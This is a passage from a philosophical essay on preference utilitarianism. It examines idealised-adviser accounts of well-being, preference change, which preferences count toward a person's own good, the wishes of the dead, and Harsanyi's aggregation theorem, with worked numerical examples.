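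*Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's summary of Sobel's argument, describes two ways the adviser could experience the different lives. In the serial version, she lives them one after another and remembers them all. Her memories then interfere with the later lives, since she can't experience innocence again once she has lost it. In the amnesia version, she forgets each life before starting the next, so she experiences each one fresh, but she judges them at different times and her judgments may conflict.

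An invented example shows why conflict would be hard to resolve. Ines could enter a convent or go to sea. Living in the convent, she would rate it at 9 and the sea at 3. Living at sea, she would rate the sea at 8 and the convent at 4. Averaging gives the convent 6.5 and the sea 5.5. But we have no particular reason to think a unit means the same in both lives. If the ratings she gives while living at sea should be twice as large, the averages become 8.5 for the convent and 9.5 for the sea, and the advice reverses. A footnote in Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard for the view that comparing utilities is as much a problem within one person as between people.

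Rosati's own argument is about character, and her reviewer Norlin (1995) explains it by contrasting lives with ice cream flavors. A person can compare licorice and peach because she can taste one and then the other without becoming someone else. But fully appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others, or a life of stubborn obtuseness, takes a certain kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely that she had no character left from which to prefer one to the other. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, and this seems right. But we are supposed to rely on the adviser's preference, so it is a serious problem if we can't say what she would be like when she formed it.

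Gwern replies that Sobel demands an adviser who never errs, and that no moral theory could meet that standard. If some error is allowed, an adviser with patchy memories or incomplete knowledge is good enough. This works if we are using her to estimate what is good independently of her preferences. But most people who appeal to advisers hoped to avoid claiming that such goodness exists. The reply is less helpful if her preference is what *makes* a life good, because then there is nothing for her to be wrong about.

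A better reply is to require less of the adviser. Norlin suggests defining full information as everything the person is capable of knowing, and Murphy (1999), whom Gwern quotes, likewise thinks that a more modest requirement might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. But a weaker requirement could make someone's good depend on the ignorance of her time. Loeb objects to limiting the relevant facts to the science of the person's own day. That limit would imply that bleeding was good for a medieval patient, because nobody around her could have known better. A defender could avoid this by including all the ordinary facts about causes and effects, whether or not anyone knows them, and relaxing only the demand for vivid acquaintance with every life.

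One reader who commented on Gwern's summary would also accept that the test sometimes gives no verdict. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for her. The word "bald" is useful even though some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. This is a sensible way to treat Ines's case, and it causes no problem in Lonnie's, since his choice between milk and water doesn't require anybody to live a thousand lives. The test would mostly fail to give a verdict on choices between very different kinds of life, which unfortunately are the choices people most want advice about.

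### An adviser who has stopped caring about the same things

Even if the adviser reaches a clear verdict, the person she advises may not care about it. Norlin illustrates Rosati's worry with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to empathise with the friends to grasp how this feels to them. The woman has no such empathy, so her adviser's wish that she would stop may not move her. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to.

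The advice model already answers part of this. We are asking what the adviser would want in the tactless woman's place, not what her new sympathies are, and she might point out that the woman is about to lose friends whose company she enjoys. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, adds that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her, so if the woman would like to be kinder than she is, she has a reason of her own to listen. If she doesn't care about her friends and has no wish to change, neither reply gives her a reason to listen. A preference utilitarian can then drop the claim that the tactlessness is bad for her and say only that it is bad for her friends.

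Rosati is also less categorical than her objection suggests. Shemmer reports that Rosati doesn't insist that the adviser be the same person in the everyday sense, as long as the adviser's standpoint addresses the concerns that made us want a better view. Railton's claim about motivation is similarly modest. He thinks that if someone became vividly convinced that his fully informed self wouldn't want him to want something, he would feel this as a mark against acting on the desire, though he might still act on it.

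Sobel raises the nastier possibility that a being who knows everything and can appreciate every pleasure might find an ordinary life pathetic and wish it over. The advice model would then seem to imply that death was good for the person living that life. Gwern dismisses this as an obvious anthropomorphism. He is thinking of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have a machine act on what people would want if they knew more, and the dismissal makes some sense for a powerful, inhuman judge. It doesn't work for Railton, because his adviser is a human being with enhanced powers, and human beings do feel contempt and pity.

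Here again the reply depends on putting the adviser in the actual person's place. A violinist whose hands are ruined, and who can now play only as well as a keen amateur, may find the prospect unbearable. Yet an amateur who has never played any better looks forward to her quartet all week. The violinist would misjudge the amateur's life if she judged it by how it would feel to someone who remembers the concert hall. Similarly, the adviser should imagine ordinary life as it feels to someone who has never had the adviser's powers, but she may not be able to. Murphy quotes Sobel's more general point that the limits which idealisation removes do much to shape how we value things. An adviser without those limits might describe an ordinary life accurately and still not feel its attractions.

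### Why improve a preference at all?

The objections so far have been about whether anyone could do the adviser's job. David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), asks why we should need an adviser at all. Suppose you want to know the time. It makes sense to check your watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a good battery makes the watch more likely to be right. Now suppose that the time were whatever your watch showed. A flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong, so you would have no reason to replace the battery. Enoch thinks that preferences are in the same position. If they track what is independently good for us, we should improve them, but then they aren't what makes things good. If they do make things good, it's hard to see why we should improve them.

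It is awkward for Harsanyi to explain why informed preferences should count instead of actual ones, because his principle of preference autonomy makes a person's own wants the ultimate test of her good. He can't justify the change just by saying that informed preferences give more sensible results. Enoch grants that they do, but thinks a theory needs some further reason for the change, because otherwise its defenders are adjusting the procedure until it produces the answers they already believed in.

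Sobel replies with the example of a taste test. To find out which ice cream a man likes best, we might clean his palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure he is equally hungry each time. These steps help us get right how each flavour tastes to him, and we can take them without knowing which flavour he ought to like, or supposing that there is one. According to Sobel, informed preferences work in the same way, because the relevant facts are about what an option would be like and involve no judgment of value. If a woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know how badly they would get on, then in one sense she wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would have.

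This is a good answer, and it explains why nobody proposes to improve preferences by adding false beliefs. But it justifies only part of what Railton builds into A+: accurate information and the imagination to take it in. It gives no obvious reason to add iron willpower or flawless calculation, except where they help someone see the options properly. Sobel says that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast, so his defence depends on solving the problem of first kisses that he raised fifteen years earlier.

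A critic might also say that the taster wanted an enjoyable flavour all along and merely learned from the test how to get it. On this view, which Sobel attributes to Donald Hubin, we should count people's actual basic desires and use information only to find the means of satisfying them. Sobel points out that Enoch can't give this reply, since he thinks that singling out basic desires needs a justification too. A preference utilitarian may still find it attractive, because it is close to how Harsanyi treats Ron and requires no imaginary person. Its weakness is that people can come to want new things for their own sake, as Harsanyi's engineering student did with mathematics, and the student may have had no earlier desire that mathematics would satisfy.

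Enoch makes the large concession that his argument has less force against someone who proposes to *reform* our notion of value, keeping its useful parts, than against people who claim to describe what we already mean by it. Sobel lists Railton and Brandt among those who offered their theories as reforms. Enoch later wrote a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, whose title suggests that Sobel had done little to persuade him.

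### Choosing who to become

So far we have idealized the adviser and held the actual person fixed, but people also change, and they can often foresee it. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* gives the example of Paul, who has an artist's values and is choosing between art school and business school. If he goes to art school, he will keep his values and become a struggling artist. If he goes to business school, he will gradually acquire a banker's values and then have a successful career in banking.

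Voorhoeve distinguishes two kinds of preference. Paul's limited preferences rank situations on the assumption that his values stay the same. His extended preferences also rank the values he might come to have. Many changes of taste cause no difficulty because they alter only limited preferences. For example, a woman who cares only about pleasure books a fish restaurant for her birthday and then loses her taste for fish. She still thinks the most enjoyable dinner is the best one, so we can judge the fish restaurant and any alternative by that standard. Paul's case is harder because the standard he judges by changes.

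We can put numbers on Paul's preferences by asking him about gambles. We assign a value of 1 to his best outcome, being a successful artist with an artist's values, and 0 to his worst, being a struggling artist with a banker's values. He is indifferent between being a struggling artist with his present values and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. That gives the struggling artist's life a value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. He rates being a successful banker with a banker's values at 0.3, but once he is that banker, he will rate it at 1. Voorhoeve gives no figure for how the banker would rate the artist's life in retrospect, so we will assume 0.1.

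| Whose values judge | Struggling artist with an artist's values | Successful banker with a banker's values |
|---|---|---|
| Paul now | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Paul as a banker | 0.1 | 1 |

If we judge each life by the values Paul would have while living it, banking scores 1 and art 0.8. This respects Paul's opinion of his life at every moment, but it ignores his present wish to remain someone who cares about art. It would also favour drifting into any values that are easy to satisfy. If we judge both lives by his present values, art scores 0.8 and banking 0.3. But if he becomes a banker anyway and likes it, we would have to say that he is doing badly, by standards he gave up years ago, and that changing him back would do him good.

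Averaging across the two sets of values doesn't help much. If Paul holds an artist's values for thirty years and a banker's for ten, we might weight them three-quarters and one-quarter. The artist's life then scores 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625, and the banker's 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.475. As Voorhoeve points out, weighting by time implies that Paul the banker would benefit from evening classes to recover his taste for art, although he sees no value in them. The weights are also an odd guide to the original choice, because how long he holds each set of values depends on which school he picks.

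Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes an even worse case, in which someone knows that she will prefer to be unmarried if she marries and married if she doesn't. Either choice will be wrong by the preferences she ends up with.

More information won't settle Paul's choice, because Voorhoeve's numbers already represent the preferences Paul would have after ideal deliberation with all the pertinent facts. Railton ties a person's good to a time, so Paul at twenty and Paul at fifty have different advisers. The advisers could agree if fully appreciating both lives brought their preferences together, but that would require a kind of comparison that Sobel and Rosati think no single mind can make.

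Voorhoeve suggests giving up on preferences here and measuring welfare by a list of things that people with very different values recognise as important, such as health, leisure, family life, success in one's main projects, and the conditions for keeping or developing the values one wants. The usual objection is that a common list overrides people's own views of their good. Voorhoeve replies that no measure based on preferences fully respects the views of someone like Paul either. That is a fair reason to use the list where a person's deepest standards change, but it doesn't show that we need one to decide what Lonnie should drink.

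### Three kinds of preference compared

Moving from actual to informed to idealised preferences removes more kinds of error at each step, and leaves more of the answer to guesswork.

| Preference | What it corrects | What it assumes | How far anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Nothing | What a person wants now is what counts, even if she is mistaken | Ask her and watch what she chooses, though answers can shift with the presentation |
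| Informed | False or missing facts, and failure to use them | Under the mistake she has aims definite enough to give an answer | Tell her the facts and ask again, or infer the answer from her other aims |
| Idealised | Narrow experience, weak imagination and faulty reasoning as well | Her improved self would reach a definite verdict, and that verdict would speak for her | Let her try a little of each option, or ask people who have lived both ways; nobody can ask the improved self |

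Idealised preferences still give us a reason to look further. Rosa might feel differently about the class if she knew what reading is like, which is a reason to offer her a free month and see. The result would be evidence of what she wants after a month of lessons, which is about as close as anyone can get to her ideal adviser.

Anna doesn't have a month, so to put an idealised figure on Leo's wish for the clinic, she has to guess how he would feel if he could vividly imagine every course his illness might take. His aunt thinks he would treasure the hope the clinic gives him, and puts the figure at 7. His doctor thinks he would see the weeks of treatment as wasted, and puts it at 2. The stranger's operation stands at 6, so the money goes to Leo if Anna accepts the aunt's guess and to the stranger if she accepts the doctor's. Leo can't tell them anything that would show which guess is right.

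## Deciding which preferences bear on a person's own good

Anna wants Leo to get better, and she would probably still want this however much she learned or imagined. Leo gains if he gets better, but it is less clear whether Anna also gains, apart from any relief she feels. If a person's life goes well to the extent that their preferences are satisfied, it seems that she does. This is plausible when a mother wants her child to recover, but much less so in every other case where one person wishes another well.

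### The stranger's recovery

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal. He feels sorry for the stranger and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit hearing about it. According to what Parfit calls the Unrestricted Theory, every satisfied preference improves a person's life, so the recovery was good for Parfit. He finds this implausible and rejects the theory.

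Most people will agree with him, but a preference utilitarian can't explain why just by saying that Parfit never learns of the recovery. The deceived wife never learns of the deception either, and she is supposed to be worse off. Perhaps the recovery doesn't count because it happens in someone else's life, or because the wish was a moment's sympathy and had nothing to do with Parfit's plans. These two explanations lead to different limits on which preferences bear on a person's good.

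### A father who dies for his sons

The possibility of self-sacrifice also seems to require a limit on which preferences count toward a person's own good. Overvold says in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice* that an act of self-sacrifice must be voluntary, informed and contrary to the person's own interest. If a person's interest is whatever he most wants, all things considered, when he knows the facts, then anything he does voluntarily and knowingly is in his interest, and self-sacrifice is logically impossible.

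Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, quotes Overvold's example of a father who wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college. He isn't rich, but he has a huge life insurance policy, so he ends his own life and the sons get their education. Heathwood adds that the father would otherwise have had a long and satisfying life, despite passing spells of guilt, and that his sons would have done reasonably well without college. The father knows all this and still prefers to die. If his preference determines which life is better for him, his death is not a self-sacrifice.

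Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, argues that if everything a person cares about is part of her own good, she has no motive left for putting the general good above it. This is especially awkward for utilitarians, who often ask people to accept less so that others can have more.

Heathwood thinks we can solve the problem without excluding any preferences. We add up the satisfied and frustrated desires within each life, rather than asking the father which life he prefers. In a version with invented numbers, his sons' education adds 50 to the short life and the frustrations of dying subtract 10, for a total of 40. In the long life, satisfying other desires adds 10 a year for thirty years and guilt subtracts 10 a year for five, for a total of 250. The long life is better for him by 210, so he makes a real sacrifice in choosing the short one, even though he prefers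 it.

The method also works for sacrifices that last only an evening. Heathwood's Alice badly wants to go dancing but chooses to help at a soup kitchen. To tell whether this is a sacrifice, we have to compare the desires she satisfies there with those she would have had at the disco, such as wanting to hear a particular song or dance with a particular partner. Those desires could have been stronger than any she has at the soup kitchen, even though she chooses to stay there and even if she knew in advance that she would have them.

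I think this answers the charge that self-sacrifice is impossible, but adding up desires can imply that an addiction improves your life, which is hard to believe. Parfit imagines someone offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an intense desire for another injection, and you will always have a supply. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. If each morning's desire has strength 10, satisfying them all adds 3,650 a year to your total, which could easily outweigh your regret at being an addict.

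We could ignore desires that a person would rather not have, as Tomasik's reply about addicts suggests. But Parfit points out that someone in agony strongly wants the agony to end and would rather not have that desire either. If we ignored that desire, we would have to say that the agony wasn't bad for him. Parfit instead counts only global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. An addict would prefer a life without the addiction, so on this view the drug makes his life worse.

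But the father's preference for the short life is also about his life as a whole. If we count it as it stands, Overvold's problem returns. Parfit avoids this because he would also exclude what the father wants for his sons, so he still needs a limit on which preferences count toward a person's own good.

### Trying the limits on a dying father

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, describe the usual way to limit a preference theory of well-being. It should count only self-regarding preferences, since a preference for giving to charity, say, doesn't seem to be about the giver's own well-being. They call this refinement straightforward but concede that where to draw the line is subtle. Sobel calls the work of drawing it "scandalously neglected".

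To test the proposals, suppose Idris is dying and most wants his eight-year-old daughter to flourish after his death.

Some views count only preferences whose satisfaction makes a difference to the person's experience. Parfit calls a view of this kind Preference-Hedonism. On this view, Freud did better to think clearly in torment, since he preferred that state of mind, and preferences about the stranger's recovery don't count. But neither do preferences about the daughter's future. Idris can benefit only from believing, while he is alive, that she will be all right, so a friend who lies to him convincingly does him as much good as one who will really look after her. This is the kind of fool's paradise that Harsanyi wanted to avoid.

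In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen writes that he wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he will know that they are, and he suspects that people are especially reluctant to give up preferences like this. He also considers the view that only the pleasure of experiencing a satisfied preference has value. If that pleasure is valuable, it is hard to see why other pleasures aren't, and someone who counts those too is no longer a pure preference utilitarian.

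Parfit's Success Theory counts all of a person's preferences about his own life, whether or not he knows how things turn out. Parfit denies that Idris would be expressing a preference about his own life if he said he wanted to live the life of a man whose daughter flourishes. For example, when Parfit cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where someone later cut one more cheek, but nothing has happened to Confucius.

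Parfit imagines an exile who can't communicate with his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, this isn't bad for the exile, but it is bad for him if their lives go badly because of his mistakes in bringing them up, since he strongly wanted to be a successful parent. On this view, Idris benefits if his daughter flourishes because of the habits he taught her, but not if she flourishes because her aunt took over and corrected his mistakes.

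I don't think the Success Theory fits what a loving father cares about. If Idris had to choose between his daughter thriving thanks to her aunt and just getting by thanks to him, he would choose the first. The theory counts his wish to have been a good father but not his wish that she be well, which matters more to him.

Overvold's limit is even stricter. As Sobel explains it, a preference counts only if the outcome logically requires the person to exist at the time. A woman can't have a happy husband without existing, so Overvold adds that her own involvement must be the reason for her preference. Her husband's happiness then doesn't count, but being there to see it or cause it does. As a rough test, Sobel compares how much she wants to cause or see it with how much she wants it simply to happen. If those preferences have strengths of 9 and 7, only the difference of 2 bears on her good.

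Nothing that happens after Idris's death can count under this limit. Heathwood reports that Brandt accepted Overvold's argument about self-sacrifice. But in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, Brandt finds the limit counterintuitive and rejects the whole desire theory. Sobel thinks the limit also lets in too much. It admits my desire to keep a promise, because I can't keep one without existing, but I may want to keep it out of duty rather than for my own good.

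We could instead judge a preference by how central it is to the person's aims, whatever it is about. This would suit Heathwood, at least in part, since he objects to ignoring people's desires for the success of their children or their most cherished projects. The passing sympathy for a stranger in Parfit's example wouldn't count, but Idris's hopes for his daughter would.

| Which preferences count | The stranger recovers | Idris's daughter flourishes because of him | She flourishes because of her aunt |
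|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Good for Parfit | Good for Idris | Good for Idris |
| Only those whose satisfaction he experiences | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Only those about his own life (Parfit) | No effect | Good for Idris | No effect |
| Only those that require him to exist at the time (Overvold) | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Only those central to his aims | No effect | Good for Idris | Good for Idris |

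Counting only central aims gives the most natural results here, but it still allows what happens to strangers to affect a person's own good. Sobel asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or give your career an important boost. Someone could choose the forest without thinking that it would do more for her own well-being. But if saving forests is her central aim, this limit implies that saving a forest she never visits can make her life go better. Likewise, someone whose central aim is to cure a disease would gain from the recovery of patients she never hears of.

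Overvold's father has a central aim too, and counting it makes his sacrifice smaller. On the earlier figures, he loses 210 if his sons' education counts and 260 if it doesn't. That result doesn't strike me as absurd. Suppose the insurance company had refused to pay. The father would have died for nothing, which seems worse for him as well as for his sons. Someone who accepts Parfit's limit could reply that he wanted his act to succeed, and that this was a preference about his own life. But he wanted it to succeed because he wanted his sons to have an education.

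### Promises to the dying

Hare, in his paper in Sen and Williams's collection, considers a man who promises a dying father that he will look after the children, and then gives the promise no weight. Hare argues that breaking the promise harms the father's interests, because frustrating a person's desire is against his interest even if he never knows about it or is already dead. A fully informed and clear-headed man may want above all that his children should not starve after his death, and it is then prudent for him to seek whatever will prevent it.

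A broken promise may harm someone in two ways, by deceiving him and by leaving his wish unfulfilled. Suppose that Idris's friend makes the promise with no intention of keeping it. Idris doesn't want anyone to deceive him, and that is a preference about his own life, so Parfit could agree that the friend wrongs him in a way that is bad for him. Now suppose that the friend is sincere but dies in an accident a week after Idris does, and that Idris's daughter goes hungry. Nobody has deceived Idris, but Hare's principle still implies that things have gone badly for him. Parfit's limit implies this only if her hunger shows that Idris failed as a parent. Hare's verdict follows from his wider view about which preferences count, and the wrongness of breaking promises doesn't establish that view.

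Some people will find it strange that anything can harm a man who no longer exists. Parfit has a good reply for those who already think that the exile's failure as a parent is bad for him even though he never learns of it. Death only guarantees that he will never find out, and they already accept that this makes no difference. We can say that his children's failure after his death makes it true that he had a worse life, without saying that his condition gets worse on the day they fail.

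Hare asks anyone who still disagrees to set interests aside and consider what they would prescribe if they were the one on the deathbed. He would not permit others to make him deathbed promises and then ignore them. This is enough for his theory, which needs only the desire, but it doesn't show that satisfying the desire is good *for* the dead man. A preference utilitarian who begins with each person's good has to claim that it is.

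If the wishes of the dead count in proportion to their strength, they can also count for too much. Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines choosing which of two worlds should continue: one where living beings have the experiences they want, or one where everyone has died but the things they wanted still exist. On this view, we should choose the empty world if the dead wanted those things strongly enough. A defender could reply that the case is unlikely, because most people want things for those who come after them, and an empty world can't satisfy those preferences. But the conclusion would be no better if the case did arise.

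### Wishes that a person has given up

Living people have past preferences too. Rønnow-Rasmussen describes Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed selling, but she has changed her mind and now mildly wants him to sell. If her old preference had strength 8 and her new one has strength 3, counting both by strength alone means that Tom should keep the house, even though this would frustrate her current preference for the sake of one she no longer holds.

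Parfit points out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A child who wants to be a train driver probably wants this only if he still wants it when he grows up. If the sister's opposition was like this, it lapsed when she changed her mind. But Rønnow-Rasmussen observes that not every past preference is conditional. Someone may want to give money to Oxfam in the future even if he has become too selfish by then to want to give it.

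We could give past preferences less weight, or count them only when they don't conflict with present ones. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that if satisfying a preference is valuable in itself, that value can't depend on whether another preference competes with it. He considers judging each kind of satisfaction on its own merits, but this abandons the single value utilitarians want to add up.

A more modest rule would count a preference until the person gives it up. Tom's sister has given hers up, while Idris still held his when he died, so we can respect deathbed wishes without holding people to everything they used to want. The rule explains the difference between the two cases without claiming that a satisfied preference is worth less because it is old. It doesn't help with the empty world, since the dead never changed their minds, or with the Oxfam donor, who wanted his change of mind not to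 count.

### A person's good and what matters to her

If only preferences about my own life bear on my good, a stranger's recovery does not add to it, even if I want the stranger to recover. But this limit also excludes much of what love consists in, since loving someone includes wanting things for them that have nothing to do with oneself. If we widen the limit to include those wishes, people we have never met can affect how well our lives go, provided we care about them enough. Judging preferences by how central they are draws a better line, but we still have to decide how central a preference must be to count.

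Sobel's answer is to stop requiring a person's good to include everything that matters to her. Under his autonomy principle, each informed person decides which of her concerns others should promote for her sake, knowing how they will combine them with everyone else's. She can choose the rain forest over good coffee without having to claim that the forest is good for her. He compares someone who ignores this choice to a waiter who takes an order for salad, asks what the customer would want if health didn't matter, and brings ice cream. (How concern for others should enter the social total is a further question.)

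Preference utilitarians who accept the principle would no longer be adding up how well people's lives go, so they would have to give up the link between a person's good and the right act. Sobel also takes seriously Sen's objection that an idealist's readiness to sacrifice his well-being for a cause doesn't entitle everyone else to ignore his well-being. Sobel suggests that basic needs should count whatever the person chooses. Even if Idris put all his weight behind his daughter's future, the hospital would still have to treat his pain.

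## Adding up preferences and setting each person's weight

After deciding which of a person's preferences count, we still have to combine them with everybody else's. Utilitarians add them up, but for a long time they gave little reason for adding. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that Bentham tells us to sum the good and bad an act does to each person but never argues for summing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, add that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare also took summing for granted. In 1955 Harsanyi published a theorem that derives summing from assumptions that don't mention it.

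### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem covers gambles as well as certain outcomes, since most acts could turn out in more than one way. A person obeys expected utility theory if we can give each outcome a number such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. She must be able to rank any two gambles, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. Adding the same chance of some third outcome to both gambles must never reverse her preference, and however good or bad an outcome is, there must be some odds that would offset it.

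Harsanyi makes three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences obey expected utility theory.
2. The social ranking, which orders gambles as better or worse overall, obeys it too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, neither is better overall.

It follows that the social ranking goes by a weighted sum:

W = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ is the first person's utility and *a*₁ is a fixed weight. These assumptions alone allow a weight to be zero or negative. To make every weight positive, we can also assume that a gamble is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

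Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with fruit. In a version of their example, Alice likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like bananas best and coconuts least. Each cares only about their own fruit. We give each person a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut, and we set the social value at 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. Now compare two ways of using a fair coin:

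- Together: on heads, Alice gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry. On tails, both get coconuts.
- Apart: on heads, Alice gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. On tails, Alice gets a coconut and Bob gets a strawberry.

Either way, Alice has a 50% chance of an apple and a 50% chance of a coconut, so she is indifferent. Bob is indifferent for the same reason, so neither gamble is better overall. Since the social ranking obeys expected utility theory, this means that:

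½W(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½W(apple, coconut) + ½W(coconut, strawberry)

Doubling both sides shows that the value of giving both people the fruit they like equals the value of giving Alice hers plus the value of giving Bob his.

Suppose Alice is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, so an apple has utility 0.6 for her. If Bob gets a coconut either way, he is indifferent too, so giving Alice the apple must have 0.6 of the social value of giving her a banana. If her banana has a social value of 0.7, her apple contributes 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If Bob's banana has a social value of 0.3 and a strawberry has utility 0.5 for him, giving him a strawberry contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The total social value is 0.57, with a weight of 0.7 on Alice's utility and 0.3 on Bob's.

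An egalitarian will object to the coin step, because Alice and Bob always do equally well under Together, whereas under Apart one always does better. Greaves accepts that anyone who thinks equality is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject the third assumption. Harsanyi would answer that neither Alice nor Bob prefers Together, so it isn't better for anybody. He wanted to leave no room for "the separate interests of a superindividual state". This won't persuade the egalitarian, but preference utilitarians can hardly reject the assumption, since they already hold that only people's preferences matter.

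Other critics, including the economist Peter Diamond, doubt that the social ranking should obey expected utility theory. Suppose two patients equally need one dose of medicine. Expected utility theory implies that if it is equally good for either to have it, tossing a coin is no better than handing it to whoever is nearer, yet many people think the coin is fairer. A preference utilitarian can reply that if the patients want a fair chance, that preference already belongs in their utilities.

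### Counting a son twice

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose Anna ranks outcomes by 2 × Leo's utility + 1 × the stranger's. On the original figures, she gives Leo the money, by 8 to 6. If both men are indifferent between two gambles, her totals for the gambles are equal, so she satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions. She would still satisfy them if she gave Leo's utility a weight of 100. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) says the weights in Harsanyi's result "may be arbitrarily chosen".

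The formula doesn't even settle whether two people have equal weights. If we double all of Leo's utilities and halve his weight, his treatment scores 8 with a weight of 1. The new numbers describe his preferences just as well, so Anna could claim to be weighting the two men equally without changing any of her decisions. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the general point that a theorem like Harsanyi's can't guarantee equal weights unless the size of the units on each person's scale means something.

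To rule out Anna's weights, we need a common scale and a further premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk assume that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose Leo could be at level 6 and the stranger at level 4, or the other way round. Anna's weights give these outcomes totals of 16 and 14, which violates the premise. But a mother who favours her son will reject the premise for that reason, and whether she is entitled to reject it is a question about partiality.

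### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi has an argument for the premise, which he traces in his 1977 paper to Adam Smith's idea of an impartial but sympathetic spectator. Imagine an observer who must choose between two policies without knowing whose life she will live. She has an equal chance of being each person affected, and if she turns out to be Leo, she will have his illness and his tastes. Harsanyi thinks that the policy she would rationally prefer is the morally better one. Her expected utility is the average:

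(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

If Anna pays for the clinic, the observer has a 50% chance of gaining 4 and a 50% chance of gaining nothing, which averages 2. The operation averages 3, so the observer prefers it. As long as the same people exist either way, ranking by the average gives the same results as ranking by the sum.

Rawls used a similar thought experiment to reach a different conclusion. His observer can't use probabilities and must choose the policy whose worst position is best. In the earlier choice between a policy with levels of 10 and 2 and one with levels of 6 and 5, Harsanyi's observer prefers the first because its average is higher, while Rawls's prefers the second. It is hard to see why Rawls withholds the probabilities, since an equal chance of being anyone is a natural way to represent impartiality. But one can still doubt that self-interested choice under ignorance is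 a good guide to morality, because the person left at level 2 never agreed to a gamble, and it is little comfort to him that the observer would have taken it.

The observer doesn't solve the problem of scales either. When she imagines being Leo, she adopts his ranking of outcomes, but she still has to compare his gains with the stranger's. If she thinks one of Leo's units is worth two of the stranger's, the clinic averages 4 and the operation still averages 3. The equal chance stops Anna from favouring Leo because he is her son, but it doesn't show how much he gains.

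### Whether these utilities measure well-being

Amartya Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, raised a different objection. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, which may depend on how people feel about risk as well as on how much they stand to gain. Mr X, who paid $5 for a slim chance of $1,000, may just enjoy betting at long odds.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the objection with a person whose utility is the square root of her well-being. Suppose this is true of both Alice and Bob, and one policy gives them each a well-being level of 4, while another gives Alice 9 and Bob 0.

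| Policy | Total well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 9 and 0 | 9 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

The sum of well-being is higher under the unequal policy, but Harsanyi's sum of utilities is higher under the equal one. Alice is also cautious about her own prospects and would rather have 4 for certain than toss a coin for 9 or 0, because 4 gives her a utility of 2 and the coin toss gives her an average of 1.5. Harsanyi's theorem therefore links caution about one person's prospects to concern about inequality between people. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off can accept all the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism without a further premise.

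One possible premise is that an even chance of doubling your well-being or losing all of it is exactly as good for you as keeping what you have. Utility would then rise in proportion to well-being. But the philosopher John Broome finds the premise implausible at first sight, and most people would surely refuse the gamble.

Greaves has a better reply. She calls the critics' complaint "a semantic storm in a teacup" because she thinks that before decision theory, nobody had a definite idea of what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another, so there was no established quantity for Harsanyi to get wrong. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow her analogy of boxes in a warehouse. We can tell which box is bigger by seeing which one fits through the door, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume. Doubling the sides gives four times the area and eight times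 the volume. If "amount of well-being" is similarly unclear, Harsanyi is free to define it in terms of gambles.

The strength of a preference can be defined in other ways, and they can give different results. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in poor health would be as good as one year in good health. Suppose a man with a bad back would trade two years of his present life for one healthy year. On a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), that puts his present life at 0.5. He might also accept an operation to cure his back only if the risk of death were no more than 20%, which puts his present life at 0.8. The 0.8 may partly reflect a fear of gambling with his life, or it may be the better measure.

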